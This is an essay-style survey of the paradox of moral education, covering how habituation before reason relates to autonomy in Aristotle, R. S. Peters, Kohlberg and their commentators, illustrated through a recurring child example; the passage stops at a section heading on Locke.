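# The Paradox of Moral Education: Shaping Values Before Reason

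## What is the paradox of moral education?

The paradox of moral education is a puzzle in the philosophy of education about how people come to have values of their own. Parents and teachers usually hope that a child will grow into an adult who judges right and wrong independently. But small children cannot yet weigh the arguments for or against a value, so adults begin by setting an example, praising, scolding and keeping to routines. They shape the child without the child's reasoned agreement in order to produce someone who agrees or disagrees for reasons. It is hard to see how this shaping leads to independent judgment, and not obvious that anyone has the right to attempt it.

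The British philosopher of education R. S. Peters named the paradox of moral education in 1963. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who held that good habits must come before arguments about the good. John Locke held a similar view in 1693. In *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*, the Icelandic philosopher Harðarson quotes Locke's warning that a child who is not "used to submit his Will to the Reason of others" will hardly listen to his own reason when he is old enough to use it.

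### A toddler and a truck

Consider Anna, a two-year-old at a playgroup, who takes a truck that another child, Sam, is holding. Her father hands it back, tells her it is Sam's and finds her something else. The next week the same thing happens. He lets her see him ask before he borrows things, and he is visibly pleased when she waits her turn. After some months she mostly stops grabbing.

The rule she is learning matters more than the truck. Cuypers (2014), in *R.S. Peters' Comprehensive Theory of Moral Education*, explains that Peters counted rules about property, contracts, injury and the care of the young among the few that any rational person can see are necessary to social life.

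Anna's father is using habituation, which means forming a person's desires, feelings and conduct through repeated and usually guided practice. In *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, the philosopher Vigani describes how this usually happens, using "please" and "thank you" as the example. Adults first model the behaviour, often before the child can speak, and then correct the child directly. Later they prompt instead, at first with a question and eventually with only a raised eyebrow, until the child says the words unprompted. Parents can do all this without teaching ethics, just as they can correct a child's pronunciation without teaching phonics.

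Successful habituation produces a habit, which is a settled tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, with or without thought. According to Cuypers, Peters thought that habits involve some automatism in routine situations, but that people can review a habit when the routine breaks down.

The father's methods are forms of non-rational influence, that is, influence that does not work by offering reasons the person can assess. The term is not a criticism, since it also covers smiles and bedtime routines. Stating a reason does not by itself make the influence rational. Most parents in this position would add something like "Sam will be sad". Kristjánsson (2007), in *Aristotle, Emotions, and Education*, considers a similar remark, a warning to a child that she will hurt her sister, and judges that it need not lead the child to consider why she should not hurt people. At two, Anna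 may respond mainly to the parent's tone and look.

Her father presumably wants more than a child who does not grab. Three six-year-olds might all leave the truck alone, but with different feelings. One is afraid of a scolding, another is fighting the urge to take it, and the third sees that it matters to Sam and is content to leave it with him. Only the third is on the way to what Aristotle meant by a virtue of character, a stable state of feeling and choosing well, such as courage or generosity. Full virtue also needs practical wisdom, the ability to see and reason out what a situation requires. Anna will need some of that quite soon, because the rule about other people's things has exceptions. For example, she should take a marble from Sam's baby brother if he is about to swallow it.

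Autonomy is the ability to assess one's own values and to keep, change or reject them for reasons one accepts. At sixteen, Anna may ask why things should belong to particular people at all, or why Sam's family has so many more of them. She may well end up agreeing with her father, but she is still autonomous if she could have examined the rule and reached a different conclusion.

### The palace and the courtyard

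Peters set out the puzzle in his essay *Reason and Habit: The Paradox of Moral Education*, first published in 1963 in *Moral Education in a Changing Society*, a collection edited by William Roy Niblett. On 9 December of that year he gave his inaugural lecture at the University of London Institute of Education, *Education as Initiation*. Both titles reflect his view that education brings children into a shared inheritance of knowledge and conduct that they could not work out alone. Later writers tend to cite the essay's 1974 and 1981 reprints, which is probably why Harðarson and others place the puzzle in the 1970s.

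According to Kristjánsson, two schools dominated thinking about moral education in those decades. Behaviourists trained conduct, chiefly through reward and punishment. Cognitive-developmental psychologists studied how children's moral reasoning matures, and accused the behaviourists of anti-intellectualism. Peters wanted room for both habit and reason. He held that children can and must "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of ...". The "must" is the stronger claim, because it makes habit the only way to reason.

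The puzzle behind the image runs as follows:

1. Moral education aims at autonomous people, who act on values they have assessed for themselves.

2. Young children cannot yet assess the values that adults teach them.

3. Adults therefore have to begin with non-rational influence, and with habituation in particular.

4. Habituation settles much of what a person wants, notices and feels, and so affects what the person will later accept as a good reason.

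5. So moral education has to begin with a method that seems to work against its own aim.

The claim that young children cannot assess values is empirical, and the age at which they begin to do so is open to dispute. But the argument requires only some early period in which children cannot assess values and adults cannot simply wait until they can. The fourth step is more contentious. Vigani thinks the paradox is merely apparent and rests on a mistaken picture of habituation as mindless drilling that leaves children less able to reflect.

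The steps do not lead to a contradiction, even if all of them are true. A contradiction would require Anna to be both able and unable to assess her values at the same time, but she is unable at two and, with luck, able at sixteen. People become able to do things by starting before they can do them. Kristjánsson gives the example of novice skaters, who are pushed onto the ice and eventually learn to skate. The aim of moral education would be impossible only if early training affected judgement so permanently and completely that nobody could ever assess what their upbringing gave them. That is a much stronger psychological claim than the fourth step makes, and it is hard to reconcile with the many people who had strict upbringings and later reasoned their way out of some of what they learned.

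Harðarson, following the philosopher Graham Haydon, therefore calls the puzzle a quandary and denies that it is a paradox in the logical sense. According to Curren (2013), in *Motivational Dimensions of Moral Learning*, Peters ultimately regarded it as an empirical question about how children develop. Still, there is a tension worth worrying about. Anna's father is training her to feel that taking the truck is wrong, but he hopes that she will one day consider with an open mind whether it is. He needs some account of how the training and the hope fit together.

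### Three questions under one name

Writers on the paradox do not always have the same difficulty in mind. Kristjánsson separates a psychological puzzle from a moral and political one, and Curren, an American philosopher, presses a further difficulty about criticising one's own upbringing. That makes three questions:

- How can habit lead to reason?

- What gives anyone the right to shape a person who cannot yet agree?

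- Can people who have grown up this way judge the values they were given?

Suppose psychologists had worked out in detail how habit leads to reason. In Anna's case, perhaps her father's corrections drew her attention to Sam's face, she began to expect his distress, and by six she was offering reasons of her own. This would not show that her father had the right to do what he did. If he had terrified her into leaving the truck alone and she had still grown up thoughtful, the method would have worked, but most people would say that he had wronged her. Kristjánsson makes the general point that even if science solved the psychological puzzle, one might still find something morally wrong with habituation. He lists worries that Curren had raised in earlier work, namely that habituation manipulates children, closes off ways of life they might have chosen, and relies on force. Kristjánsson does think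 that solving the psychological puzzle goes a long way towards solving the moral one. That seems right as far as it goes, since nobody could defend habituation as a path to reason if it never led there.

The father may have a right to correct Anna, perhaps because Sam has a claim to keep his truck and because somebody has to look after her while she cannot look after herself. Even so, it remains unclear how his corrections could teach her to judge for herself. He could act within his rights and still raise a woman who, at thirty, respects other people's property only because breaking the rule makes her anxious, and who cannot judge the rule itself. Many parents would reply that Anna will thank her father one day. Philosophers call this later endorsement, meaning that a person comes to approve of the influence that formed their values. But if the training also produced her gratitude, her thanks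 are weak evidence that he trained her well.

Anna's ability to reason within the morality she was raised with is easy to confuse with the ability to judge it. At sixteen she may reason very well about property, working out whether a friend who lost a borrowed bicycle owes a new one and defending her answer. Yet she may never ask whether the rules of ownership are fair, because her early training makes the question feel shameful or silly.

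Curren turns this into a dilemma. If a person's early training limits her capacity to criticise the morality she learned, people brought up in that morality have no rational assurance that it is not deficient. If Anna had grown up in a place where only boys could own toys, that rule might have felt as natural to her as the one her father taught her. If her training does not limit her capacity for criticism, she can also criticise the feelings that incline her to put moral reasons first. She might then reason herself into free-riding, taking other people's belongings while relying on them to respect hers.

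Better habituation does not obviously remove the dilemma. Curren agrees with Nancy Sherman, a scholar of Aristotle, that good habituation resembles coaching, with plenty of talk between adult and child, and that this explains much of how habit can lead to reason. But he asks whether a coach who shapes a learner's perceptions, desires and judgements thereby enables her to judge what she has learned. The dilemma also differs from indoctrination, which is teaching that leaves people holding beliefs they cannot or will not reassess (philosophers disagree about which feature of the teaching makes it indoctrination). Some teachers deliberately train children to associate doubt with evil or danger, but Curren sets those methods aside because the dilemma is supposed to affect even the best moral education.

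Suppose, finally, that Anna does manage to examine the rule about other people's things carefully, with no sign that her training is holding her back, and decides to keep it. Her decision supports the rule, but it does not explain how a two-year-old who responded to frowns became able to make it, or settle whether her father was entitled to frown before she could have an opinion.

A more permissive father would face the same puzzle. Anna would still learn from the playgroup, perhaps that whoever pulls hardest keeps the truck, and a neutral upbringing is arguably impossible. Curren traces the problem to the fact that all children begin by immersion, imitation and training, without which they would never acquire a language or learn to exchange reasons. People now raise the question about adults too, because many adults regularly talk with AI systems, which might change what users want by means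 they cannot assess at the time.

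## What did Aristotle think habituation does before reason can?

Aristotle gave the oldest detailed answer to the question of how habit can lead to reason, mainly in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, from about 350 BCE, and the last two books of the *Politics*. He thought that early practice gives children the likes, dislikes and experience of good conduct from which later arguments about ethics have to start. Someone who lacks these can hear the arguments but will get little out of them. Aristotle is clear that practice has to come first, but he is much less clear about how a child who behaves well because an adult told her to do so begins to want to behave well, and scholars still disagree about this.

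### The part of the soul that listens

In the last chapter of Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle divides the soul into a part that has reason and a part that lacks it. Some of the non-rational part handles nutrition and growth and has nothing to do with reason. The rest is the seat of appetite and desire, which can resist reason or obey it. Aristotle compares desire that resists reason to a paralysed limb that moves left when its owner means to move right. As evidence that desire can also obey, he points out that people warn, scold and encourage one another, which would make little sense if desires never responded.

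On this view, a weak-willed person knows what is best and does something else. A self-controlled person does what is best despite wanting to do something else. In a temperate or brave person, desire and reason agree. So the six-year-old who leaves Sam's truck alone but has to fight the urge to take it is developing only self-control.

Aristotle compares the way desire responds to reason to the way people heed their fathers. For small children the comparison is almost literal. Suppose Anna, now four, has brought biscuits to playgroup and Sam has none. Her father says "let Sam have one", and she does, though she would rather keep them all. She cannot yet work out for herself when she ought to share, so her desires have to respond to her father's judgement instead of her own.

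The virtues divide in the same way. Practical wisdom belongs to the part of the soul that reasons, and virtues of character such as generosity belong to the part that desires. Aristotle opens Book II by claiming that intellectual virtue comes mainly from teaching, and so needs experience and time, while virtue of character comes from habit. He notes that the Greek word for this kind of virtue, *ethike*, is a slight variation on *ethos*, habit.

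Aristotle argues that the virtues of character do not come from nature, because training cannot change what a thing does by nature. Throwing a stone upwards ten thousand times would not train it to move that way. People do change with practice, so he thinks nature gives them only the capacity for virtue, which practice must complete. We have sight before we use it, but we acquire virtues by practising them, as we learn the lyre by playing it. Playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, so learners need teachers. Aristotle concludes that the habits people form in childhood make "all the difference".

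Aristotle gives practical wisdom a different origin because repetition alone does not teach a person why an action is good. Repetition might make Anna want to share, but she would still need to learn why sharing is good. Burnyeat (1981) explains that teaching in Aristotle's main sense is "explanatory illumination", the conveying of understanding. Practical wisdom also takes experience of particular situations. In *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics*, Jimenez (2019) argues that good habits give a person the right aims, while experience (*empeiria*) helps her recognise when those aims apply and how to achieve them. For example, a generous child whose biscuits contain nuts still has to know that nuts make Sam ill.

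The division between habituation and teaching is not absolute. Aristotle wrote that intellectual virtue comes "mainly" from teaching, and he also held that nobody can have practical wisdom without virtue of character, or full virtue of character without practical wisdom. Jimenez reports that some commentators conclude that habituation produces both kinds of virtue. She prefers to treat habituation and teaching as two sources that work closely together, partly because Aristotle criticised Socrates for treating all the virtues as forms of practical wisdom.

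### Why practice comes first

The order of education in the *Politics* follows from this psychology. In Book VII, Aristotle says that children have anger, wishes and desires from birth, while reasoning develops as they grow. He concludes that education should look after the body first and then train the appetites, for the sake of reason. In Book VIII he adds that practice must come before theory, and he sends boys to the wrestling master before they begin their studies.

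Aristotle's most developed example is music. He thinks that virtue consists in "rejoicing and loving and hating aright", and that melodies and rhythms imitate anger, gentleness, courage and other states of character. A child who gets used to enjoying an imitation of courage is therefore not far from enjoying courage itself. Few people now would share his belief that tunes in the Dorian mode produce a settled temper, or that the flute is too exciting for schools. But he also thinks children should learn to play as well as listen, because people who have never performed find it difficult to judge a performance. They can give up playing when they are older and still be able to judge music.

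The child cannot assess the music when she starts, and learning to play it enables her to assess it later. But she may become a good judge only of the music she grew up with, and Aristotle does little to calm that worry when he turns to politics. He says that education should mould citizens to suit their form of government, which would presumably mean one sort of character in a democracy and another in an oligarchy. He also says that citizens belong to the state and not to themselves, a view that leaves little reason to ask what gives anyone the right to shape a child.

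### Do just acts require a just person?

In Book II, chapter 4 of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle raises an objection to his own claim that people become just by doing just acts. The objection is that people who do just acts must already be just, in the same way that people who produce grammatical sentences already know grammar. If so, people who are not yet just cannot do the acts that are supposed to make them just.

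Aristotle's first reply is that the objection doesn't hold even for grammar. Someone can write a correct sentence by luck or because another person told them what to write, but they are a grammarian only if they write it from their own knowledge of grammar. As Russell (2023) explains, people write as beginners before they can write as experts, much as Kristjánsson's novice skaters learn by skating.

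Aristotle then argues that virtue demands more than skill does. A well-made product is good whatever was going on in the maker's mind, so a craftsman needs only the relevant knowledge. An act can be just, however, without the agent doing it justly. To act as a just person does, the agent must meet three conditions:

1. She knows what she is doing.

2. She chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake.

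3. She acts from a firm and unchangeable character.

Anna's gift to Sam is generous because it is what a generous person would do in her place, but she is not yet generous. She knows little more than that her father wants her to share, she did not choose to share for its own sake, and she may refuse tomorrow. The circle disappears because the acts that make someone virtuous need only look like a virtuous person's acts. Aristotle thinks that knowledge counts for little here, that the other two conditions count for everything, and that people come to meet those two by doing just acts often. He compares people who prefer to theorise to patients who listen carefully to the doctor but follow none of the instructions.

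Hampson, in *Aristotle on the Necessity of Habituation*, argues that Aristotle is answering someone who thinks virtue is nothing more than virtuous action, rather than solving a puzzle about how a learner can start. If that view were right, one generous act would make Anna generous, and she would not need to practise. The remark about idle patients fits this reading well. On either reading, though, Aristotle has to distinguish what a learner does from how a virtuous person does it.

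A related difficulty appears later in life, when learners try to choose well for themselves. In *Aristotelian Habits*, Makin (2013) begins with Aristotle's view that people cannot deliberate about what they know they will not achieve. New parents become good parents by making a parent's decisions, but if they know they are not yet good at it, they apparently cannot decide to parent well. Makin answers that novices mostly do not realise they are novices. If he is right, Anna's father is also learning by practice, and it probably helps that he does not always notice he is a novice.

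### "The that" and "the because"

Aristotle makes his strongest claim for habituation in Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he explains who should attend lectures on ethics. He says that an inquiry has to start from things the student already knows, so a student of ethics must have grown up with good habits. In W. D. Ross's translation, "the fact" is the starting point, and a student who finds it plain enough will not need "the reason" at first. Many scholars prefer the more literal "the that" and "the because".

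Anna grasps *the that* when she can see that Sam ought to have a biscuit. She will grasp *the because* when she can explain it, perhaps by saying that giving the right amount to the right people is part of living well. In the same book, Aristotle lists several ways of grasping first principles, including induction, perception and "a certain habituation". So habituation gives people some of the premises they reason from, as well as the self-control to act on their conclusions.

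A lecturer might argue that generous acts are admirable, that a good life consists largely of admirable acts, and therefore that a good life includes generosity. A student who has never found a generous act admirable will not accept the first premise, and the rest of the lecture cannot persuade them of it. Even a student who followed the argument might not act on it. Aristotle says lectures on ethics are wasted on the young because they lack experience of life and tend to follow their passions, when the point of the subject is to act well. He adds that some older people are just as youthful in character.

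Aristotle returns to the subject in the last chapter of Book X. If arguments were enough to make people good, he says, those who supply them would have earned great rewards. Arguments can encourage young people who already love what is noble (*kalon*, which also means fine or admirable), and doing something because it is noble comes close to doing it for its own sake. But most people avoid wrongdoing because they fear punishment, and have no idea of the noble because they have never tasted it. Habit has to prepare the student's soul for argument as a farmer prepares the soil for seed. Someone who lives by their emotions will not listen to an argument against doing so, and would not understand it if they did. Aristotle leaves some room for exceptions, calling it "hard, if not impossible" to remove long-standing traits by argument. He also thinks adults need laws to keep them in good habits.

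So Aristotle accepts the claim in the paradox that worries many modern readers, that early training affects what a person will later count as a good reason. He thinks that is the purpose of the training. But this leaves him open to Curren's worry that people may have no assurance that the morality they grew up with is sound. A child raised among people who admire ruthlessness also has starting points that seem plain to her. Aristotle would say hers are wrong, but she could say the same about Anna's.

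Understanding why an action is right (*the because*) can revise some of what habit taught. Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on Learning to be Good*, says that Aristotle's lectures are for people who already want and enjoy virtuous action, and that they help such people better understand what they should do and why. Anna may have picked up the idea that she should always give away as much as she can. If she later learns that generosity lies between meanness and wastefulness, she has a reason to correct that idea. Whether explanation could ever lead her to reject the love of generosity itself is a harder question, and Aristotle does not seem to have thought that a well-raised person would need to ask it.

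### What changes the learner's mind?

Anna gives Sam a biscuit because her father asks her to, while a generous person gives for the sake of giving. Aristotle's answer to the circle does not make clear how repeating the first kind of giving leads to the second.

*Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue* (Curzer, 2002) lists what virtue requires. A virtuous person can tell which acts are virtuous, understands why they are, wants to do them for their own sake, reliably does them, and reliably has the right feelings. Practice easily explains the reliable conduct, teaching explains the understanding, and Aristotle suggests that music trains the feelings. That leaves the ability to tell which acts are virtuous and the desire to do them for their own sake. Anna's father can help with the first by telling her. But if she has shared her biscuits forty times because he asked, we still need to explain why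 she might come to want to share for its own sake.

Burnyeat thinks that a child learns to enjoy sharing. She may believe that sharing is noble because someone told her so, but she has not learned it for herself until she loves sharing because it is noble and enjoys doing it. Guided practice lets her discover that what she heard was true. Perhaps Anna notices that she likes sitting with Sam while they both eat, and begins to offer him a biscuit before her father speaks. Burnyeat has good support in Aristotle, who treats the pleasure or pain people feel in acting as a sign of their character and says that a good upbringing teaches them to feel both at the right things.

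But Anna gives up a biscuit when she shares. Curzer objects that learners do not yet have the right feelings, so they will often find virtuous acts unpleasant. Even virtuous people do not always enjoy them, since brave soldiers get wounded. The explanation may also be circular. If Anna enjoys sharing because it is generous, she must already value generosity, which her enjoyment was supposed to explain. If she enjoys it because Sam laughs or her father smiles, she may stop enjoying it when they no longer react that way.

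The reviewer of Jimenez's book on shame for the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* (2021) points out that children who are made to take piano lessons often come to enjoy playing for its own sake, so familiarity might do the same for good conduct. Curzer rejects a similar comparison with games because getting better at a game usually makes it more fun, whereas a stingy person can be competent at giving things away and still hate doing it. This objection seems right about paying debts but less convincing about sharing biscuits with a friend, where the pleasures of company and of giving are hard to separate.

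Curzer believes that pain moves the learner. In his reconstruction, people first behave well because they fear punishment. They internalise the punishment as shame, learn from being shamed which acts are wrong, and then practise better conduct because they regret their lapses. Teachers wait until the end to explain why good acts are good. He admits that the stages are somewhat speculative. Anna's father might take the bag away when she refuses to share. Later she feels ashamed when Sam sees her eating alone, and later still she regrets not sharing as she walks home. This account explains better than Burnyeat's why a child would share when she does not feel like it.

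Curzer's account does not explain why Anna would come to find sharing attractive. She could avoid the shame by finishing her biscuits before she reaches the playgroup. Aristotle's wording also fits the account poorly. When he says that people who act only from fear have never tasted the noble, he seems to mean that they lack a pleasure. An unexplained switch from avoiding pain to loving generosity is also no easier to understand than one from obedience.

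In *Aristotle on Becoming Virtuous by Doing Virtuous Actions*, Jimenez (2016) argues that learners sometimes act for the sake of the noble before they have a settled disposition to do so. In *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good* (2021), she says the sense of shame makes this possible by turning young people's attention to whether their actions and character are praiseworthy. Wanting to deserve praise is different from wanting praise. Suppose Anna gives Sam a biscuit she has dropped on the floor, and her father says how kind she is. She will be delighted if she wants only praise, but if she squirms, she already cares a little about being generous.

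Critics ask where this concern comes from. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that Aristotle thinks nature gives people only a neutral capacity, which can develop into virtue or vice, while Jimenez's account needs an inborn leaning towards the noble. The *Bryn Mawr* reviewer accepts that babies can register pleasure as good and pain as bad, but asks what faculty could make them aware of the noble. Shame also depends on other people's values. In a playgroup where children admire whoever ends up with the most, Anna might feel ashamed of giving biscuits away. Jimenez replies that learners with a proper sense of shame care about the opinions of decent people and use their own judgement in choosing whom to listen to. This is plausible for a young adult, but four-year-old Anna did not choose her father as the person to learn from.

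In *The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle*, Hampson argues that learners don't need a good motive to begin with. On this account, doing virtuous acts lets them discover something about those acts, which can change what they want. They learn things by doing an act that they don't learn by watching someone else do it. Anna has seen her father share many times, but when she shares a biscuit with Sam, she may find that he is pleased because of something she did, and that she minds losing the biscuit less than she expected. She could discover this even if she shared only out of obedience. The account fits Aristotle's view that children should play music as well as hear it.

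The difficult case for Hampson is a child who does exactly what Anna does but discovers only that she has one biscuit fewer. Something must lead Anna to look at Sam while the other child looks at the bag. It might be the inborn leaning that Jimenez proposes, or Anna's father saying "look how pleased he is" at the right moment. If the father's guidance matters this much, it matters what kind of activity habituation is. Hampson's *Aristotle on the nature of ethos and ethismos* treats "non-rational" as a misleading label for it, while Harley's *The Goal of Habituation in Aristotle* defends a more mechanical reading.

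The accounts are easier to combine than the dispute suggests, because a child could be moved by different things at different ages. Singpurwalla (2022), reviewing Jimenez's book, proposes such a sequence. At first the learner wants other people's approval, but she also wants to be worthy of it, so she begins to think about what is really praiseworthy. As she keeps acting well and her reason develops, she comes to appreciate that an act is fitting or in proportion, and she takes pleasure in that. Eventually she no longer needs the approval. Anna would have reached this point if she gave Sam a biscuit while her father was out of the room and never mentioned it.

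This proposal seems the most promising, since it gives shame an important role without making it the source of the love of the noble. But it requires children to have some sense of what is fitting from early on. Singpurwalla recognises that if this sense develops late, the learner's pleasures may again have little in common with the virtuous person's. Aristotle remarks that reasoning develops as children grow, but this does not settle whether a four-year-old already has enough of it.

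## How did R. S. Peters think habit could lead to reason?

Peters thought that children learn their first rules from adults by habituation, and learn to reason about morality as their idea of a rule changes. At three, Anna leaves other children's toys alone because her father is cross when she takes them. At eight, she does so because taking them is against the rules. At sixteen, she may do so because she sees how people would live if nobody could count on keeping anything. Peters asked mainly how a learner's understanding changes, whereas Aristotle's commentators mostly ask how her desires change. He argued that Anna could not understand the rule as she does at sixteen if nobody had given her rules when she was small.

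Peters worked on this question for almost two decades, and reprinted the 1963 essay in *Moral Development and Moral Education* (1981). Haynes (2013), in *R. S. Peters*, credits his background in social psychology with making him more pragmatic than many analytic philosophers. That background may also explain why he looked to psychologists for part of his answer.

### The form and the content of morality

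Peters distinguished the form of morality from its content. Cuypers explains that the form consists largely of a few higher-order principles: impartiality, the consideration of people's interests, freedom and respect for persons. Peters called these principles procedural because they guide people in settling a moral question without giving the answer. He thought anyone who reasons about what to do in a democratic society takes these principles for granted. The content is more specific and differs more between cultures. It includes rules about punctuality and tidiness, the duties of a parent or a citizen, and worthwhile activities such as science and poetry.

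Suppose Anna, at ten, has promised to feed Sam's rabbit while he is away, and a friend then invites her to the seaside for the day. The principle that she should consider everyone's interests does not help her much unless she already knows what a promise is and what people owe to someone who relies on one. On most days she needs only the rule that she should keep promises. She needs the principle when rules conflict, for instance if her grandmother falls ill on the same day, or when somebody asks why promises matter.

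Cuypers assigns the basic rules that any society needs, such as the one about property, to the form of morality, but he also lists them among the things that children learn well by habituation. This overlap helps Peters because it means that habituation can lead a child to something that reason would also recommend. Anna can pick up the rule about property from her father's frowns at two and defend it by argument at sixteen. If her father trained her never to eat with her left hand, she might find at sixteen that she had no reason to defend that rule.

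### How a child's idea of a rule changes

Peters took his account of the order of development from the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg described six stages on three levels. On the preconventional level, children obey rules to avoid punishment or to get what they want. On the conventional level, they obey to win approval, and later to uphold an established order. On the postconventional, or autonomous, level, people see rules as expressing principles they need to live together, above all justice. Kohlberg claimed that children everywhere go through the stages in this order without skipping any. He applied this claim only to the form of their judgements, since he knew that different societies teach different rules.

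Cuypers compares the levels to ways of believing in God. One person believes because it is comforting, another because a trusted priest says so, and a third because the arguments seem sound. All three believe the same thing, but only the third could say what would count against it.

Peters accepted Kohlberg's sequence of stages but thought Kohlberg had left out much of what parents do. Kohlberg dismissed the teaching of particular virtues as a "bag of virtues" approach. He also held that adults cannot teach a child to move up a stage but can only stimulate the move, for example by asking whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Peters objected that, on this account, children seem to do nearly all the work on their own. He agreed that just telling a small child a principle is no use, but he thought teachers do more than tell. They can set out examples and point to what the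 examples have in common until the child catches on, which is also how children learn grammar. If Anna complains that Sam has kept her scooter and her father reminds her how Sam felt about the truck, he is teaching her in this way.

Kohlberg also had evidence against the bag of virtues. In studies published by 1930, the American researchers Hartshorne and May gave children opportunities to cheat. A child who cheated in one situation was not especially likely to cheat in another, and most children cheated a moderate amount. Kohlberg inferred that people use words like "honest" mainly to praise and blame. O'Leary (1981), in *Moral Education, Moral Character, and the Virtues*, replies that this follows only if virtues are habits. A talkative person often does the same type of thing, but an honest person may withdraw other people's money as their agent one day and deposit it the next. So the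 studies may show that few of the children were honest, but not that "honesty" is an empty word.

O'Leary's reply is also an objection to Peters, who counted honesty among the specific virtues that children acquire as habits. If O'Leary is right, Anna's father can train her to leave money alone, but she must still learn to judge when taking it is honest. Peters could accept this because he never claimed that habituation was enough.

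### Why Peters thought that habit had to come first

Peters argued that people can learn a moral code by habituation and still learn to reason about it later. He also made the stronger claim that nobody can learn to reason about morality without first learning a code this way.

In Peters's later papers, Cuypers finds two logical arguments for the stronger claim. The first is that people have to understand what it is to follow a rule before they can ask whether a rule is justified. Before Anna can move from "Dad will be cross" to "is this rule fair?", she has to learn, on the conventional level, that a rule can apply to her even when nobody will punish her for breaking it. The second, the one about the rabbit, is that principles mean little to someone who has no specific rules to apply them to. Peters also argued on practical grounds that children have to respect other people's property long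 before they can explain why, or nobody could live with them, and that adults would be exhausted if they had to reason about every rule before acting.

These arguments give good grounds for thinking that children must learn some rules before they can assess any, but they do not show that adults have to teach the rules by reward and punishment. Peters reached that conclusion by claiming that children at the conventional level cannot grasp the reasons behind a rule. He thought explanations therefore do not help them, and that adults can teach them rules only by using reward or punishment, praise or blame. Here he borrowed from B. F. Skinner's behaviourism, which he otherwise criticised, although he also left room for example and imitation.

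This is probably the weakest step. A four-year-old may not see why people need a rule about property, but she can see that Sam is crying. An adult who tells her why he is crying gives her more than praise or blame. Peters thought that children feel concern for others well before they understand principles about other people's interests.

Peters came to think that the puzzle was partly empirical. He could argue by reasoning alone that Anna must have rules before she can criticise them, but he needed evidence to know when explanations begin to help her, or how much fear a child can feel about a rule and still be able to question it later. If psychologists found that three-year-olds respond to reasons, he would have to give reward and punishment a smaller role, though most of his argument for starting with rules would still hold.

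### Which habits help?

Spiecker (1999), in *Habituation and Training in Early Moral Upbringing*, quotes Peters as saying that children must acquire the habits they need "in a way which does not stultify the development of a rational code" later on. Peters evidently thought that only some habits stultify this development.

Having a habit, acting from habit and learning by habituation are different things. Anna, who has the habit of returning what she borrows, acts from habit when she hands back Sam's pencil without thinking. But if he asks for his penknife while he is in a rage, she can stop and decide to keep it until he has calmed down. Peters thought habituation may involve drill but need not. It is also only one way to acquire a habit. Anna might reason at sixteen that she ought to check her change and then make a habit of it.

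On this account, a habit can be automatic on an ordinary day without blocking reason. The dangerous habits would be those a person cannot interrupt when the situation changes, perhaps because she learned them under threat. Peters also recognised that people may drop a habit when the rewards and punishments behind it stop. A child who shares only for stickers has not lost the ability to reason about sharing, but the stickers have not brought her any closer to doing so.

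Spiecker makes the difference more precise using a distinction adapted from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A single-track habit is a tendency to do one set thing in set conditions, such as stopping at the kerb. A multi-track habit is an ability to follow a rule appropriately in varying circumstances. Comforting people who are upset, for example, might mean hugging one child and leaving another alone. A single-track habit can develop into a multi-track one, as when a child who always washes her hands before dinner later learns about germs and recognises exceptions. Perhaps Peters's best example of a helpful habit comes from a remark that Spiecker reports. Peters thought that paying attention to other people's suffering is not itself a virtue, but that a child who has this habit may be more easily moved to compassion.

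Peters thought habituation could do little to teach some things. Nobody can grasp the principle of considering people's interests without the concept of an interest, and he did not see how conditioning could provide that concept. He also thought training has at most an indirect effect on motives and strength of will. Sanderse (2023) notes that later philosophers of education have also treated habituation mainly as a method for the early stages of moral development.

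The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott doubted that most people needed to go much further. Laursen (2013), in *Michael Oakeshott, Wendy Brown, and the paradoxes*, quotes his warning, from the 1948 essay "The Tower of Babel", that "every moral ideal is potentially an obsession". Oakeshott preferred societies in which people learn to behave mostly by living among others who behave well, and less through ideals and arguments. Peters cited Oakeshott in Peters (1962), *Moral Education and the Psychology of Character*, and borrowed his idea that experience comes in different modes, such as the historical and the moral.

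Peters could agree with Oakeshott about most of daily life, but he thought that habits are no guide in unfamiliar situations, where people have to fall back on principles. A defender of Oakeshott might answer that people who have grown up in a tradition can extend it to new cases, as speakers of a language can say things they have never heard. That seems true of many people, but their habits would then be much less automatic than the ones Peters had in mind. This ability also doesn't help someone whose tradition is cruel to outsiders, because she needs impartiality more.

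### Did Peters keep reason and virtue too far apart?

In *Varieties of Incontinence* (1996), the philosopher David Carr complains that Peters treated training as a tool for reinforcing principles that people justify in some other way. Suppose Anna finds a wallet, is tempted to keep it and returns it only because of her training. By Peters's standards she has acted from habit and not from reason, so the training has improved her conduct without making her a moral agent on this occasion. Carr does not think Peters can solve this problem by appealing to Aristotle. For Aristotle, practical wisdom works from inside the values a person already has, whereas Peters followed Kant in looking for principles that could justify those values.

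Cuypers (2015), in *The Life of Reason*, denies that Peters was a Kantian in the sense that matters here. Peters rejected the contrast between cool reason and hot feeling, and held that people cannot reason well without what he called the rational passions, such as a concern for truth, a hatred of contradiction and, in practical matters, a sense of justice and benevolence. In his *Reason and Compassion* lectures, Peters (1973) attacked the assumption that reasoning is passionless. On this view, Anna returns the wallet because she would hate to be unfair to its owner, so she acts from both feeling and reason.

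This answers the charge that Peters thought of reason as cold, and it explains why a person needs to care about reasons, but it does not explain where the rational passions come from. Peters said that habituation has little direct effect on motives, so it cannot be the main source of Anna's sense of justice. He suggested that concern for others may grow out of an innate sympathy, which starts with particular people and widens. That is plausible for benevolence, but it is less clear how an obedient child comes to care whether what she is told is true.

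Graham Haydon, who also considered whether Peters was trying to combine incompatible ideas from Aristotle and Kohlberg, was more sympathetic. He noted that Peters had written about virtue and care as well as principles, and he endorsed Peters's claim that moral education needs several approaches. Haydon seems right about upbringing. Anna's father can train her to be tidy, encourage her sympathy and argue with her about fairness in the same week, and neither Aristotle's theory nor Kohlberg's rules this out. But the methods also need to work together, and Peters said little about how they would.

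Peters believed that very few people reach the autonomous level, which was part of his case for giving everyone reliable habits. Critics accused him of recommending indoctrination and a second-hand morality, since most people would apparently live by rules they had never assessed. These people may lack the education or time to go further, or their habits may be holding them back, and his theory includes no way to find out which.

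### Locke's habit of stopping to think

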